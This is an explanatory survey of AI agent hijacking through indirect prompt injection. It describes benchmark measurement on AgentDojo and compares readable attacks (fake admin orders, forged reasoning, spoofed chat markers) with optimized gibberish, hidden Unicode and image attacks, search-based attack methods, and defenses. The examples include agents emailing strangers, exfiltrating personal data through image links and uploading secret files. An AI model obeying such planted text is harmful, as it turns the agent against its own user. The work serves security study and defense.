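# Readable Instructions and Meaningless Perturbations: Two Ways to Hijack an AI Agent, and Which Defenses Stop Each

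## What is agent hijacking, and how is it measured?

Agent hijacking is an attack in which an outsider makes an AI agent act on the outsider's behalf, through content the agent reads while doing a task for a legitimate user. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text piece by piece and is trained to follow instructions) with access to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, transfer money or run code. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), classifies hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent may take in, and the agent then does something harmful that its user never wanted. Attackers usually use instructions, but a string of characters or an image pattern that means nothing to a person can also steer a model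 into the same kind of harmful action.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recounts a real incident in which an attacker opened an issue (a public bug report) with a specially crafted title on the code-hosting site GitHub. A coding agent read the title and executed the attacker's code. The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In that older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database through separate channels, but current language models have no equivalent safeguard.

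### One question about a calendar

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) includes a short example of an agent at work. The agent runs on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Its input begins with a system message from the developer, which tells it to be a helpful assistant and lists its tools. Next comes the user's task, which is to find out who else has an invitation to the networking event on May 26th. The model doesn't have this information, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a calendar function and its arguments. Software outside the model reads that text, runs the function and adds the result, a calendar record, to the end of the model's input. The model then uses the whole input, including the calendar record, to produce its next step. That would normally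 be an answer with some names in it, or another tool call if the record was not enough, and the cycle continues until the task is complete.

An attacker had added a paragraph to the calendar event's text, disguised as a high-priority order from an administrator. It instructed the model to abort the calendar lookup and call the email tool, and it supplied the recipient, subject line and message ("Hey, how is it going?"). The user had asked about a guest list, but the model replied that it would send the email as requested, and a message went to a stranger from the user's account. Hofer and colleagues also found a second text that had the same effect in the same place. It consisted mostly of word fragments and stray punctuation around a one-sentence request.

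Nothing in this sequence was a malfunction in the ordinary sense, because developers want tool results to influence the agent's next action. An agent that ignored its calendar would be useless. An attacker only needs to write into something the agent will read, and calendars are fairly easy to write into. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from email security providers about a sharp rise in attacks delivered through malicious calendar invites. The warning does not single out AI agents, but an agent that reads the calendar will also read the invites.

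A model can follow instructions in a calendar entry partly because of the chat template, the formatting step between the software and the model. The template combines the system message, the user's question and the calendar record into one long sequence, with special markers showing whether each stretch comes from the system, the user or a tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional programs, which have isolated interfaces for different inputs. In an agent, only the markers separate trusted prompts from untrusted tool output, and the same internal machinery processes the attacker's text and the user's question.

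The markers still offer some protection. Chen and colleagues point out that a well-written software library prevents text inside the calendar entry from closing its own message and opening a new one in the user's name. Attackers can only type something that looks like a marker and hope the model treats it as a real one. The entry therefore reaches the model correctly labeled as tool output, but how much weight the model gives that label depends on its training, not on the template.

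### Who attacks, and what they have to work with

A jailbreak has a different attacker. There the adversary is usually the user, who controls the input directly and wants content that the developers trained the model to refuse. In the calendar case the user is the victim, the attacker never touches the conversation, and the goal is an action. That action can be perfectly innocuous in itself. No developer trains a model to refuse to send an email that says hello, and the only thing wrong with this one is who asked for it. (The literature also has "direct" prompt injection, where the person at the keyboard tries to override the developer's system message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both the direct and the indirect kind, so the label alone does not always tell a reader who the attacker was.)

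The distinction matters because much of what researchers know about meaningless strings, and about defenses against them, comes from jailbreak experiments on chatbots. Those results are only a rough guide to how well the attacks work on agents. When Hofer and colleagues adapted two established jailbreak methods to agents, the better one succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, while jailbreak papers often report more than 80%. They attribute the gap to the hijacker's need for one specific tool call with exactly the right arguments, whereas a jailbreaker needs only a certain kind of text. Jailbreak results could also underestimate the success of hijacking, since training a model to refuse to produce dangerous content doesn't teach it to refuse to send a friendly email.

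Some vocabulary from machine learning is unavoidable from here on. A model does not process letters. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Because everything after that is arithmetic, one can compute a gradient: for each of those numbers, how a small change would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. An attack then becomes an optimization problem. Hofer and colleagues write it as

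x\*<sub>adv</sub> = arg max P(y\* | C(x<sub>fixed</sub>, x<sub>adv</sub>)),

where the maximum runs over the possible values of x<sub>adv</sub>, the text the attacker controls. In the calendar case x<sub>fixed</sub> is the system message, the user's question and the tool definitions, C is the operation that embeds the attacker's text in the calendar record, and y\* is the output the attacker wants, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to send the email.

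Researchers usually cap how much an attacker may change, and they call this cap the perturbation budget. For an image, it may be the largest permitted change to any pixel. For text, it is often a number of tokens. The gradient-based attacks of Hofer and colleagues, for example, use 15 tokens before the malicious request and 15 after it. Readable paragraphs have no comparably natural limit, because an attacker can word the same message in many ways.

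Attackers also differ in their access to the model and in whether they know what the user will ask. With white-box access, the default for a downloadable model like Qwen, they have the weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, as with a commercial model behind an API, they can only send inputs and read the replies. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the user's prompt and the surrounding data, which they concede favors the attacker. The assumption matters little on the small model Qwen3-4B, where injections that Hofer and colleagues optimized over many tasks at once did as well as injections built for one known task (45.2% against 44.6%). On GPT-5, however, the success rate of the multi-task injections fell to 0% in a domain that the optimization had not covered.

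A static attack is a fixed text chosen before anyone knows which model or defense it will be used against, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target system.

### AgentDojo

CAISI, Chen and colleagues, and Hofer and colleagues all measure hijacking in *AgentDojo*, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced. It simulates four domains. Workspace has email, a calendar and a cloud drive; Slack has team messages and web pages; Travel has flights, hotels and car rentals; Banking has accounts and payments. The stored emails, events or transactions make up a domain's state, which the domain's tools read and change. A user task might be to count today's appointments. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's Facebook security code to an outside address. Every test case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same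 domain.

The attacker's text goes into injection points, which are placeholders where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the description of an event. When the agent has finished, a short program compares the state of the environment with its state before the agent started. In the running example, it would look for an email to the attacker's address. A model that says it will send the email but gets the tool call wrong does not count as hijacked.

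Many benchmarks instead ask a second language model to judge the outcome, which is considerably less reliable. Debenedetti and colleagues worried that an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. A judge can also be wrong when nobody is trying to fool it. Hofer and colleagues used a judge model to guide their search, but not to score the results. It saw only the agent's first response, and just 52.3% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it marked as successful had achieved the attacker's goal.

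Each run produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Benign utility helps interpret a low ASR, because an agent that can barely use its tools will also fail at the attacker's tasks.

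The benchmark has grown, so older and newer averages are hard to compare. The 2024 release had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down as 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. The whole increase is in Workspace, which previously had 240. Hofer and colleagues found Workspace the hardest domain to attack on Qwen3-4B and Slack the easiest, so an average over all 949 pairs gives the most weight to the domain where agents look most secure. Their own test set avoids this by taking 20 pairs from each domain. An average also treats all attack goals alike. CAISI added injection tasks in which the agent downloads and runs an untrusted program or emails out all of the user's cloud files, and an average counts success on these the same as getting the agent to send a harmless greeting.

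Wang and colleagues make a more serious complaint. They argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks the user's prompt fully specifies. Real users often tell an agent to act on whatever it finds. AgentDojo has some tasks like this, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, and these seem to be the most dangerous. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each target, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Banking succeeded 66.7% of the time on the tasks that left the most to the agent and 13.9% of the time on the fully specified ones. The 2024 version of AgentDojo also handled only text, so it cannot measure hijacking through images.

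### One attempt or eight hundred

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. The agent looks nearly safe on a benchmark that tries each case once. But if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.01 and k = 800, that chance is 99.97%. Even with p = 0.001, it is about 55% over 800 attempts.

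Chen and colleagues therefore report ASR@800, which counts a case as lost if any of 800 attempts succeeds. Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defensive training method, lost 2.2% of AgentDojo cases to the benchmark's static attack and 78.8% to an adaptive attack under the 800-attempt rule. Repetition does not explain the whole increase, because the adaptive attack also rewrote its text according to how the model responded and ran on a subset of 80 cases.

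CAISI's experiments come closer to separating the two effects, though they tested a model from October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had tailored to that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on user tasks the red-teamers had not practiced on. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate across five injection tasks from 57% to 80%. Newer models hold up better against AgentDojo's standard attack, whose success rate stayed below 10% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro in *AutoDojo*. But fixed texts can still work, as Chen and colleagues measured a 20.8% success rate against GPT-5.5 on DTaP-Bench, a harder collection of prewritten injections.

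CAISI's second result also shows that the simple formula can be wrong. If attempts were independent, a 57% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 25 almost certain, but the measured rate was 80%. This is probably because 57% is an average over very unequal tasks. Some attacks nearly always work and others hardly ever do, so repetition adds little to either. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, whereas independent attempts at that rate would have passed 99% by the 24th. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. With adaptive attacks, the formula may instead give too low an estimate, because the attacker learns from each attempt and later ones should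 succeed more often than the first. An ASR@800 therefore cannot be calculated from a single-attempt rate and has to be measured by running the attempts.

A real attacker is unlikely to get 800 tries against one stranger's calendar, because most of the failures would be visible and the attacker would see few of the agent's replies. But the attacker can rehearse on the same commercial model through its API, using a made-up calendar, and send only the version that worked. This is less reliable than attacking the victim's own agent, which may have different tools and protections, so ASR@800 is probably best read as a rate for an attacker who can rehearse under near-perfect conditions.

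The same arithmetic applies to large public competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 frontier models, with at least one success against every model. That is roughly 19,000 attempts per model, so a success would be almost certain even if only one attempt in 4,000 worked. The more informative results are that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded and that more capable models were not always safer.

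## When does an attack carry a meaning, and for whom?

Both texts that Hofer and colleagues used to hijack the calendar agent carry some meaning. One is a fake administrator's order, and the other, though garbled, also contains a request in plain English.

A semantic attack is one whose effect depends on a message that a person could read and understand. The message need not be a command, since false data or a forged chat marker can also mislead an agent through its content. A non-semantic attack depends on a string or pixel pattern that carries no such message. White text on a white page counts as readable because a person could read it after changing the color. A reasonable rule is to allow any fixed procedure that makes a message readable, such as a decoder or a change of font, provided it doesn't involve running the target model. Otherwise every attack would count as readable, because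 anyone could run the model to find out what the attack does.

### Three tests

For the reading test, a person looks at the attacker's input, after any such procedure, and tries to work out what the attacker wants the agent to do. The person should not know the answer beforehand, because knowing it makes garbled text look clearer than it is.

The paraphrase test rewords the message and measures how far the attack's success rate falls. An attack that works through its message should keep most of its success rate when reworded. This is a matter of degree, because readable attacks can also be sensitive to tone and phrasing. For example, the method that produced the fake administrator's order has a language model rewrite the injection repeatedly, guided by how close each version came to succeeding.

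The deletion test comes from work on jailbreaks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic when it meets two conditions. It must be fluent text with ordinary perplexity, and it must contain no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)),

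so a perplexity of 1,000 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 1,000 equally likely tokens at every step. A role-play that coaxes a chatbot into explaining dangerous chemistry meets both conditions. It reads like normal prose, and there is nothing to cut out, because the harmful request is the whole prompt.

Both conditions need adjusting for agents. In a hijacking, the attacker's text is usually a short passage inside a longer innocent document. Deleting the fake order from the calendar entry ends the attack, so the deletion condition, taken literally, would classify even the plainest injection as non-semantic. A more useful test is whether deleting a short span *other than the request itself* stops the attack. The fluency condition is too strict, since a perplexity filter would flag a command in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters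 and digits) as noise, even though the command has a definite meaning.

Few experiments have run these tests directly, so most of the entries in the table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Can a person read the request? | Does it survive paraphrase? | Can deleting a short span other than the request stop it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injected command | Yes | Mostly | No | Semantic |
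| Readable command wrapped in optimized tokens | Yes | The request does, the wrapper does not | Usually, by deleting the wrapper | Hybrid |
| Command wholly rewritten as gibberish | In fragments, mostly with hindsight | Uncertain: rewording may destroy the command or recover it | Unclear, because request and gibberish share the same tokens | Between the two, nearer non-semantic |
| Encoded text or invisible Unicode | Yes, after decoding | Yes, if the attacker encodes the new wording | No | Semantic, often hidden |
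| Text that appears when an image is downscaled | Yes, in the small copy | Yes, if the attacker rebuilds the image | No | Semantic, hidden |
| Text written on an image | Yes | Mostly | No | Semantic |
| Picture puzzle | Yes, by solving it | Probably, with other pictures of the same things | No | Semantic, without text |
| Optimized image patch with no text | No | There is no message to reword | Yes, by covering the patch | Non-semantic |

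Whether the wrapped command carries a meaning depends on the model. Without the wrapper, the calendar entry still contains a request to email a greeting, and a compliant enough agent might act on that request alone.

### A command rewritten as gibberish

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) garbled the request as well. Their attack makes a chat agent copy names, contact details and other personal information from a conversation into the web address of an image. The user's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the user sees an empty reply.

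The search for such a string begins with an English instruction that has exclamation marks and other symbols scattered through it. Jailbreak searches often start from a row of exclamation marks, but Fu and colleagues found that this almost never works when the goal is a precise tool call. The algorithm then swaps tokens one at a time to lower a loss

L<sub>joint</sub> = L + λL<sub>syn</sub>.

L is the negative log-probability of the whole tool call, averaged over many sample conversations, and L<sub>syn</sub> is the same quantity for the opening syntax alone. The weight λ adds a penalty for syntax errors, because even a small one would stop the tool from being called. The loss does not reward obscurity, so Fu and colleagues obtain it by excluding English words from the candidate replacements, which pushes the search toward Hindi, Russian, Chinese and fragments of code.

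One of the resulting strings produced a correctly formed image link in all 25 test conversations on LeChat, a commercial agent from Mistral, and 70.4% of the terms it sent out were personal information. A handwritten English instruction for the same task produced the correct link only 44% of the time, although the information it extracted was somewhat more accurate (80.2%). The gibberish triggered the tool far more reliably, so it is more than a degraded copy of the English. In these tests, the string arrived as the user's own message, as if copied from a prompt-sharing website. Fu and colleagues also suggest planting it in web pages or emails, where it would reach the model as tool output and might do worse.

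The reading test gives a mixed result. The LeChat string is mostly a jumble of scripts, but it contains "names", "information" and "ONLY the Persons inputs". Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who knows the string's purpose can find traces of it, but say this reading is "only valid in retrospect". Their other strings vary in readability. One, made for the open model Llama 3.1 70B, contains a web address, the phrase "Just TWO nouns derived" and something close to "from the message". A patient reader could probably guess what it does.

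Perplexity alone doesn't show whether an attack carries a meaning. For one LeChat string, it rose from 348 at the start of the search to 5,413 at the end. But the handwritten English version already scored 260, while ordinary prose scores below 10 on the same model. A readable command full of web addresses and brackets is also unusual text by this measure.

### Hidden is not the same as meaningless

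Hiding an instruction doesn't change its meaning. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes a student who adds a line in white type to a homework file, telling a grading model to answer "C". The human grader can't see the line, but the model can still receive its characters.

A subtler way to hide instructions uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Its "Tags" block duplicates the ordinary keyboard characters in a range that almost no font displays. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several frontier models follow instructions written in these characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests the tags alongside a second encoding, in which two kinds of zero-width character stand for 0 and 1. Each letter takes eight of them, so the instruction "Reply VIOLET" becomes 96 invisible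 characters. Its test conditions range from no hint to a full explanation of the code. Comparing them is a sensible way to test whether such a string works through its message, since an explanation should help only if there is a message to decode.

Base64 text also carries a meaning only for models that can decode it. In 2025, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues sent ten harmful requests in Base64 to 14 chatbots for *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*. Three small open models could not decode the requests and gave unrelated answers. The paper still classifies Base64 by appearance, grouping it with optimized suffixes as "non-natural language". It also counts unrelated answers as successful attacks, so its average success rate of 46% for Base64 overstates how often the models followed the hidden requests.

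An input can also be both hidden and meaningless. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) appends strings of variation selectors to a harmful question that remains visible. Variation selectors are invisible characters that normally adjust how the preceding character looks. These strings do not spell out a sentence, so decoding them would not make them readable. Software that strips invisible characters would remove both these strings and Unicode tags, whether or not they carry a meaning.

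Many systems shrink an image before the model receives it, and an attacker can hide a command that appears only in the smaller copy, where a person could read it too. Shrinking computes each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others, so the attacker alters only the pixels that count most. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts such images according to the target's replies and reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed versions.

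Text can also be hidden from a machine. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an image as a success if a model fails to find the text at a resolution of 512 pixels but finds it at 64. The paper does not claim that people would miss the text at full size. An image like this could get past a filter that inspects the original and still look suspicious to the user. The criterion also tests only whether the model reads the text, not whether it obeys it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), the experimenters wrote instructions, such as not to describe the tiger, onto a picture of a tiger. Every model could report the words, but only the larger ones, such as Llava-72B and GPT-4o, followed them.

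Some semantic attacks contain no text. In NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe lead a model to write a program that prints "Hello, World". A cat beside a document becomes the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a trash can beside a document becomes a command to delete one. NVIDIA demonstrates these attacks but gives no success rates. Software that extracts text from images finds nothing to flag. A person can work out what the pictures mean, though the cat requires knowledge of Unix, and a different drawing of a printer would presumably work as well. An optimized patch has no meaning for a person to work out, and its effect depends on particular pixel values.

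### Do models read what people cannot?

The tests use a human reader as the standard. The strongest challenge to the distinction between semantic and non-semantic attacks comes from experiments in which models seem to extract content from strings that people find unintelligible. If a model interprets gibberish as an instruction, calling the attack "non-semantic" may mean only that people can't understand it.

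Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from an ordinary prompt p\* and collected 100 outputs d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>100</sub> that a model gave in response. They then searched for another prompt that made the same outputs as likely as possible:

p = arg max Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(d<sub>i</sub> | p).

This amounts to minimizing an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' output distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4 from the original. When GPT-4 was asked to guess the prompt from the same outputs, it proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which is fluent and on the same subject but was further from the original in effect, with a divergence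 of 16.3.

Part of that gap may be because GPT-4 guessed a request for a cause, while the original prompt was a request for a description. The starting point also matters, since searches that began from GPT-4's guess beat that guess on 92% of prompts, while those that began from arbitrary tokens beat it on only 54%. Still, the twins also worked on models that were not used in the search. With GPT-4 as judge, 75% of Gemini Pro's answers and 62% of GPT-4's own received the top mark, though only 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's did. These models are now old, but a string that only exploited a quirk in one model's weights should not have transferred so widely.

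Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested comprehension more directly. They shuffled the words of short passages, inserted exclamation marks, and swapped tokens until two small models were likely to translate each result back into the original. They then gave the garbled passages to five other models and asked questions about them in normal English. Some passages were about invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems.

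| Average accuracy of the five models | Original text | Shuffled text with symbols | Garbled text after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled column is the important control because shuffled text already contains the words of the original. Keywords alone therefore cannot explain why arithmetic accuracy doubled after the search. The search added something that the models could use and a human reader would hardly notice.

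Duan and colleagues also claim that models learn to follow instructions from garbled training data almost as well as from normal data. On a general benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 0.547 after training on garbled instructions and 0.557 after training on normal ones. This evidence is weaker because the model still scored 0.499 when random tokens had replaced the training instructions entirely.

This may be only partly a private language. Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one by one and found that the words left over from the original passage had the most influence on Llama-3-8B. The model seems to pick out these words, ignore most of the rest and infer a plausible order, with help from the question that follows. Performance dropped sharply when the search could not use the original words. The result therefore applies to badly scrambled language, but not to strings with no trace of the message.

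Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, also conclude that gibberish prompts are less mysterious than they look. They built ten-token gibberish prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, produce a chosen continuation, and analysed 208 of them. About a fifth of the tokens could be removed without changing the output. Others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and some were keywords with only a few workable substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada, much as it would in an English sentence. But such predictable changes were uncommon, and shuffling the tokens stopped nearly every prompt from working.

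Melamed and colleagues found that replacing any one token with an "unknown" placeholder generally hurt the twins more than it hurt normal prompts, which suggests that the strange tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements at each position and found that 76.4% of the tokens had at least one substitute that didn't hurt the prompt. The two results are compatible if many positions need *some* suitable token and the placeholder is a particularly bad one.

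Normal text behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in ordinary Wikipedia passages without changing how Pythia continued them. This suggests that gibberish prompts exploit how loosely models process all text. People can partly follow the gibberish too. The four researchers marked the tokens they thought important, and these had a median of 2 workable substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they could see the continuation, so they were again understanding the text in retrospect.

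Even when gibberish has a meaning, that meaning may not be the attacker's request. *Deciphering the Chaos* (2024) examines an optimized suffix that seems to ask for information about Scotland once the model has answered a harmful question. The suffix may work by drawing attention to a harmless topic. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) had a language model paraphrase prompts with such suffixes into readable English. Human judges shown two paraphrases and one response picked the paraphrase that belonged to the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paraphrasing can evidently recover some of what a garbled suffix meant to the model. The paraphrase test is therefore ambiguous for gibberish, because the rewording may either discard the attack or translate it into a plain injection that works just as well.

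### A scale with several dimensions

The fake administrator's order and the optimized patch remain clear opposites. Most attacks between them carry meaning in some respects and not in others, so it is more useful to compare attacks on several properties than to sort them into two kinds. Attacks differ in how visible they are, how intelligible they are once seen, how statistically ordinary they are, how much they depend on their exact form, and how concentrated they are in one place. Each defense relies on particular properties.

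A person reviewing what an agent reads can catch an attack only if it is visible and either intelligible or strange enough to arouse suspicion. A perplexity filter detects only statistically unusual text, so it tends to flag Base64, which has a meaning, as well as optimized suffixes, but it passes the fake order. Keyword filters can detect a message only if it is in text, so the picture puzzles get past them.

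Paraphrasing and random character edits disrupt attacks that depend on exact text, so they threaten an optimized wrapper far more than the sentence inside it. Defenses that delete parts of the input and check the remainder work only if the harmful material is concentrated in a short span. Pratap and colleagues point out that a fluent jailbreak has no such span to remove, because its meaning runs through the whole prompt. Training a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources works only if the attack is intelligible to the model, which must recognize an instruction before it can discount it. The evil-twin experiments suggest that a model might recognize some gibberish as instructions, but they did not test this.

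Checks on an agent's actions don't depend on any of these dimensions. Four days after Fu and colleagues reported their attack, Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying external images, which closed the leak. The same change would have blocked the English version of the command, because both versions needed the browser to fetch an image from the attacker's server.

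## How does a readable instruction take over an agent?

In the calendar example, the fake administrator's order was correctly labeled as tool output, but the model followed it anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and much less from its label. A short request addressed to an assistant sounds like something a user would write, so the model tends to treat it as the user's, wherever it came from.

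The labels mark roles with different amounts of authority. The model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. It should follow the user's instructions unless they conflict with the developer's system message, which takes priority. Many recent models also have a role for their chain of thought, the working notes they write before they answer. A model is supposed to act on those notes without questioning them, so an attacker may gain more by imitating the model's own reasoning than by imitating the user.

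### Imitating the model's own reasoning

Ye and colleagues tested this on an agent that could run shell commands and had access to a file of secrets. The user asked it to summarize a web page, which contained hidden text telling it to upload the file to a remote server. Across 100 attacks, a fake user command succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Adding a forged chain of thought that justified the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. A second language model wrote the forgeries from a few examples of the target's reasoning, with no access to weights and no trial and error. The targets all came from OpenAI, and the newest were the GPT-5 family, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

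Two checks on a chatbot version of the attack, which asked for harmful content, suggest that the forgery's success depended heavily on its style and not on having a good argument. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, did about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the target's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%. This makes forged reasoning an awkward case for the paraphrase test, because a person can read all of it but rewording removes most of its effect.

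Ye and colleagues also looked for the confusion inside the models, using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each role's markers, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect. When they relabeled real user messages as tool output, the probes in four open models still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

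The probe's ratings also predicted which attacks would work. The experimenters put the same command to steal a file into 212 different frames and ran 1,000 attempts. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group the probe rated least user-like and 70% of the time in the group it rated most user-like. The top 5% of ratings all went to frames that stated in plain words that the text came from the user.

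Ye and colleagues conclude from this that the boundary between roles does not exist in the models' internal representations, which seems too strong. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same command either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize, with and without quotation marks. A probe could tell the two roles apart with a score of 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even after the experimenters reversed the link between quotation marks and role. They then altered the model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data, using values from a run that called for a different tool. This flipped 82–98% of tool choices at layers 18 to 22 but none at layers 8 to 16, although the role was already readable before the late layers.

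*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar delay in Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 had a negligible effect on whether the model complied. So a small model can comply with an attack even when its early layers contain a detectable sign of it.

The two accounts are compatible because they rest on different tests. Yu and colleagues put every command inside a user message and varied the sentence around it, whereas Ye and colleagues varied the markers. A model could be good at recognizing that a command is part of a note but bad at telling which channel the note came through.

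### Forging the markers

An attacker can also imitate the layout of a conversation with text that looks like the chat template's markers, though planted text cannot produce genuine ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very small network could track roles perfectly by finding the last genuine marker and reading the role name after it. But training gives a model little reason to learn that rule. In normal conversations, the genuine marker, the nearest marker-like text and the style of the message all indicate the same role, so a model that relies on any of them gets the role right.

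*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which text planted in a tool result appears to end that result, then adds a fake reply from the assistant and a fake new request from the user. The attacker doesn't need to argue that the request is urgent or authorized, because the layout makes it look like the user's next turn.

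Vendors of commercial models do not publish their templates, so Deng and colleagues search for a forgery that works. They generate many variants of open models' templates, and a small neural network compresses each variant into a short list of numbers so that similar templates are close together. Bayesian optimization then fits a lightweight statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next template to try. The resulting forgeries succeeded in 79.76% of AgentDojo cases on average across seven closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. Across 942 commercial agents, the team also found more than 70 vulnerabilities that vendors confirmed. In some of these products, the software may have passed the forged markers through as genuine, which would be a conventional bug rather than a failure of the model.

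Edelman and colleagues separate the two possibilities by using only fake markers, together with text in a user's style. They compare each injection with a control in which the real user asks for the same malicious task. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks for the user and 47.8% for the attacker, while Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% and 29.7%. In four of the six models, a forged user had more than 90% of the real user's influence. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the two better, at about 65%. The attacker could insert any characters, and the tools did not escape or remove them, so an agent whose tools clean their output should do better.

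Models also rely on different cues to judge where text came from. Edelman and colleagues asked several models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes when the content was misleading than when only the markers were fake. An attack that combines fake markers with misleading content can therefore work on models with either weakness.

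### Searching for words that work

Attackers can use a search-based attack to find a voice or pretext that a model will accept. One language model proposes an injection, the target runs on it, a second model scores how close the target came to the attacker's goal, and the first model revises its proposal based on the score. The attacker needs only the target's responses, so the method works on closed models. The injections are readable because a language model writes them.

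PAIR is the simplest version, in which each search keeps improving a single candidate. Chen and colleagues run eight searches in parallel, each with one opening attempt and 29 refinements, for a total of 240 trials. The judge outputs explanations and suggested improvements along with its scores, and the attacking model's input includes its recent failures.

An attack that repeatedly revises a single prompt can get stuck on a poor idea. TAP, which *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced for jailbreaks, adds branching and pruning. Each surviving prompt produces b rewrites, a filter discards any that have drifted from the goal, and the target responds to the rest. As *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it, the evaluator scores each response from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning success, and only the best w prompts go on to the next round. A round therefore sends the target at most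 b × w queries. The search stops when an attack succeeds or after d rounds.

The genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) emphasizes variety even more. Chen and colleagues' reproduction keeps five separate populations of up to 100 injections each, and every ten generations each population passes its best injection to the next. A shared archive stores the highest-scoring injection for each combination of length and vocabulary diversity. The attacking model writes new injections using examples from both the populations and the archive, so one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.

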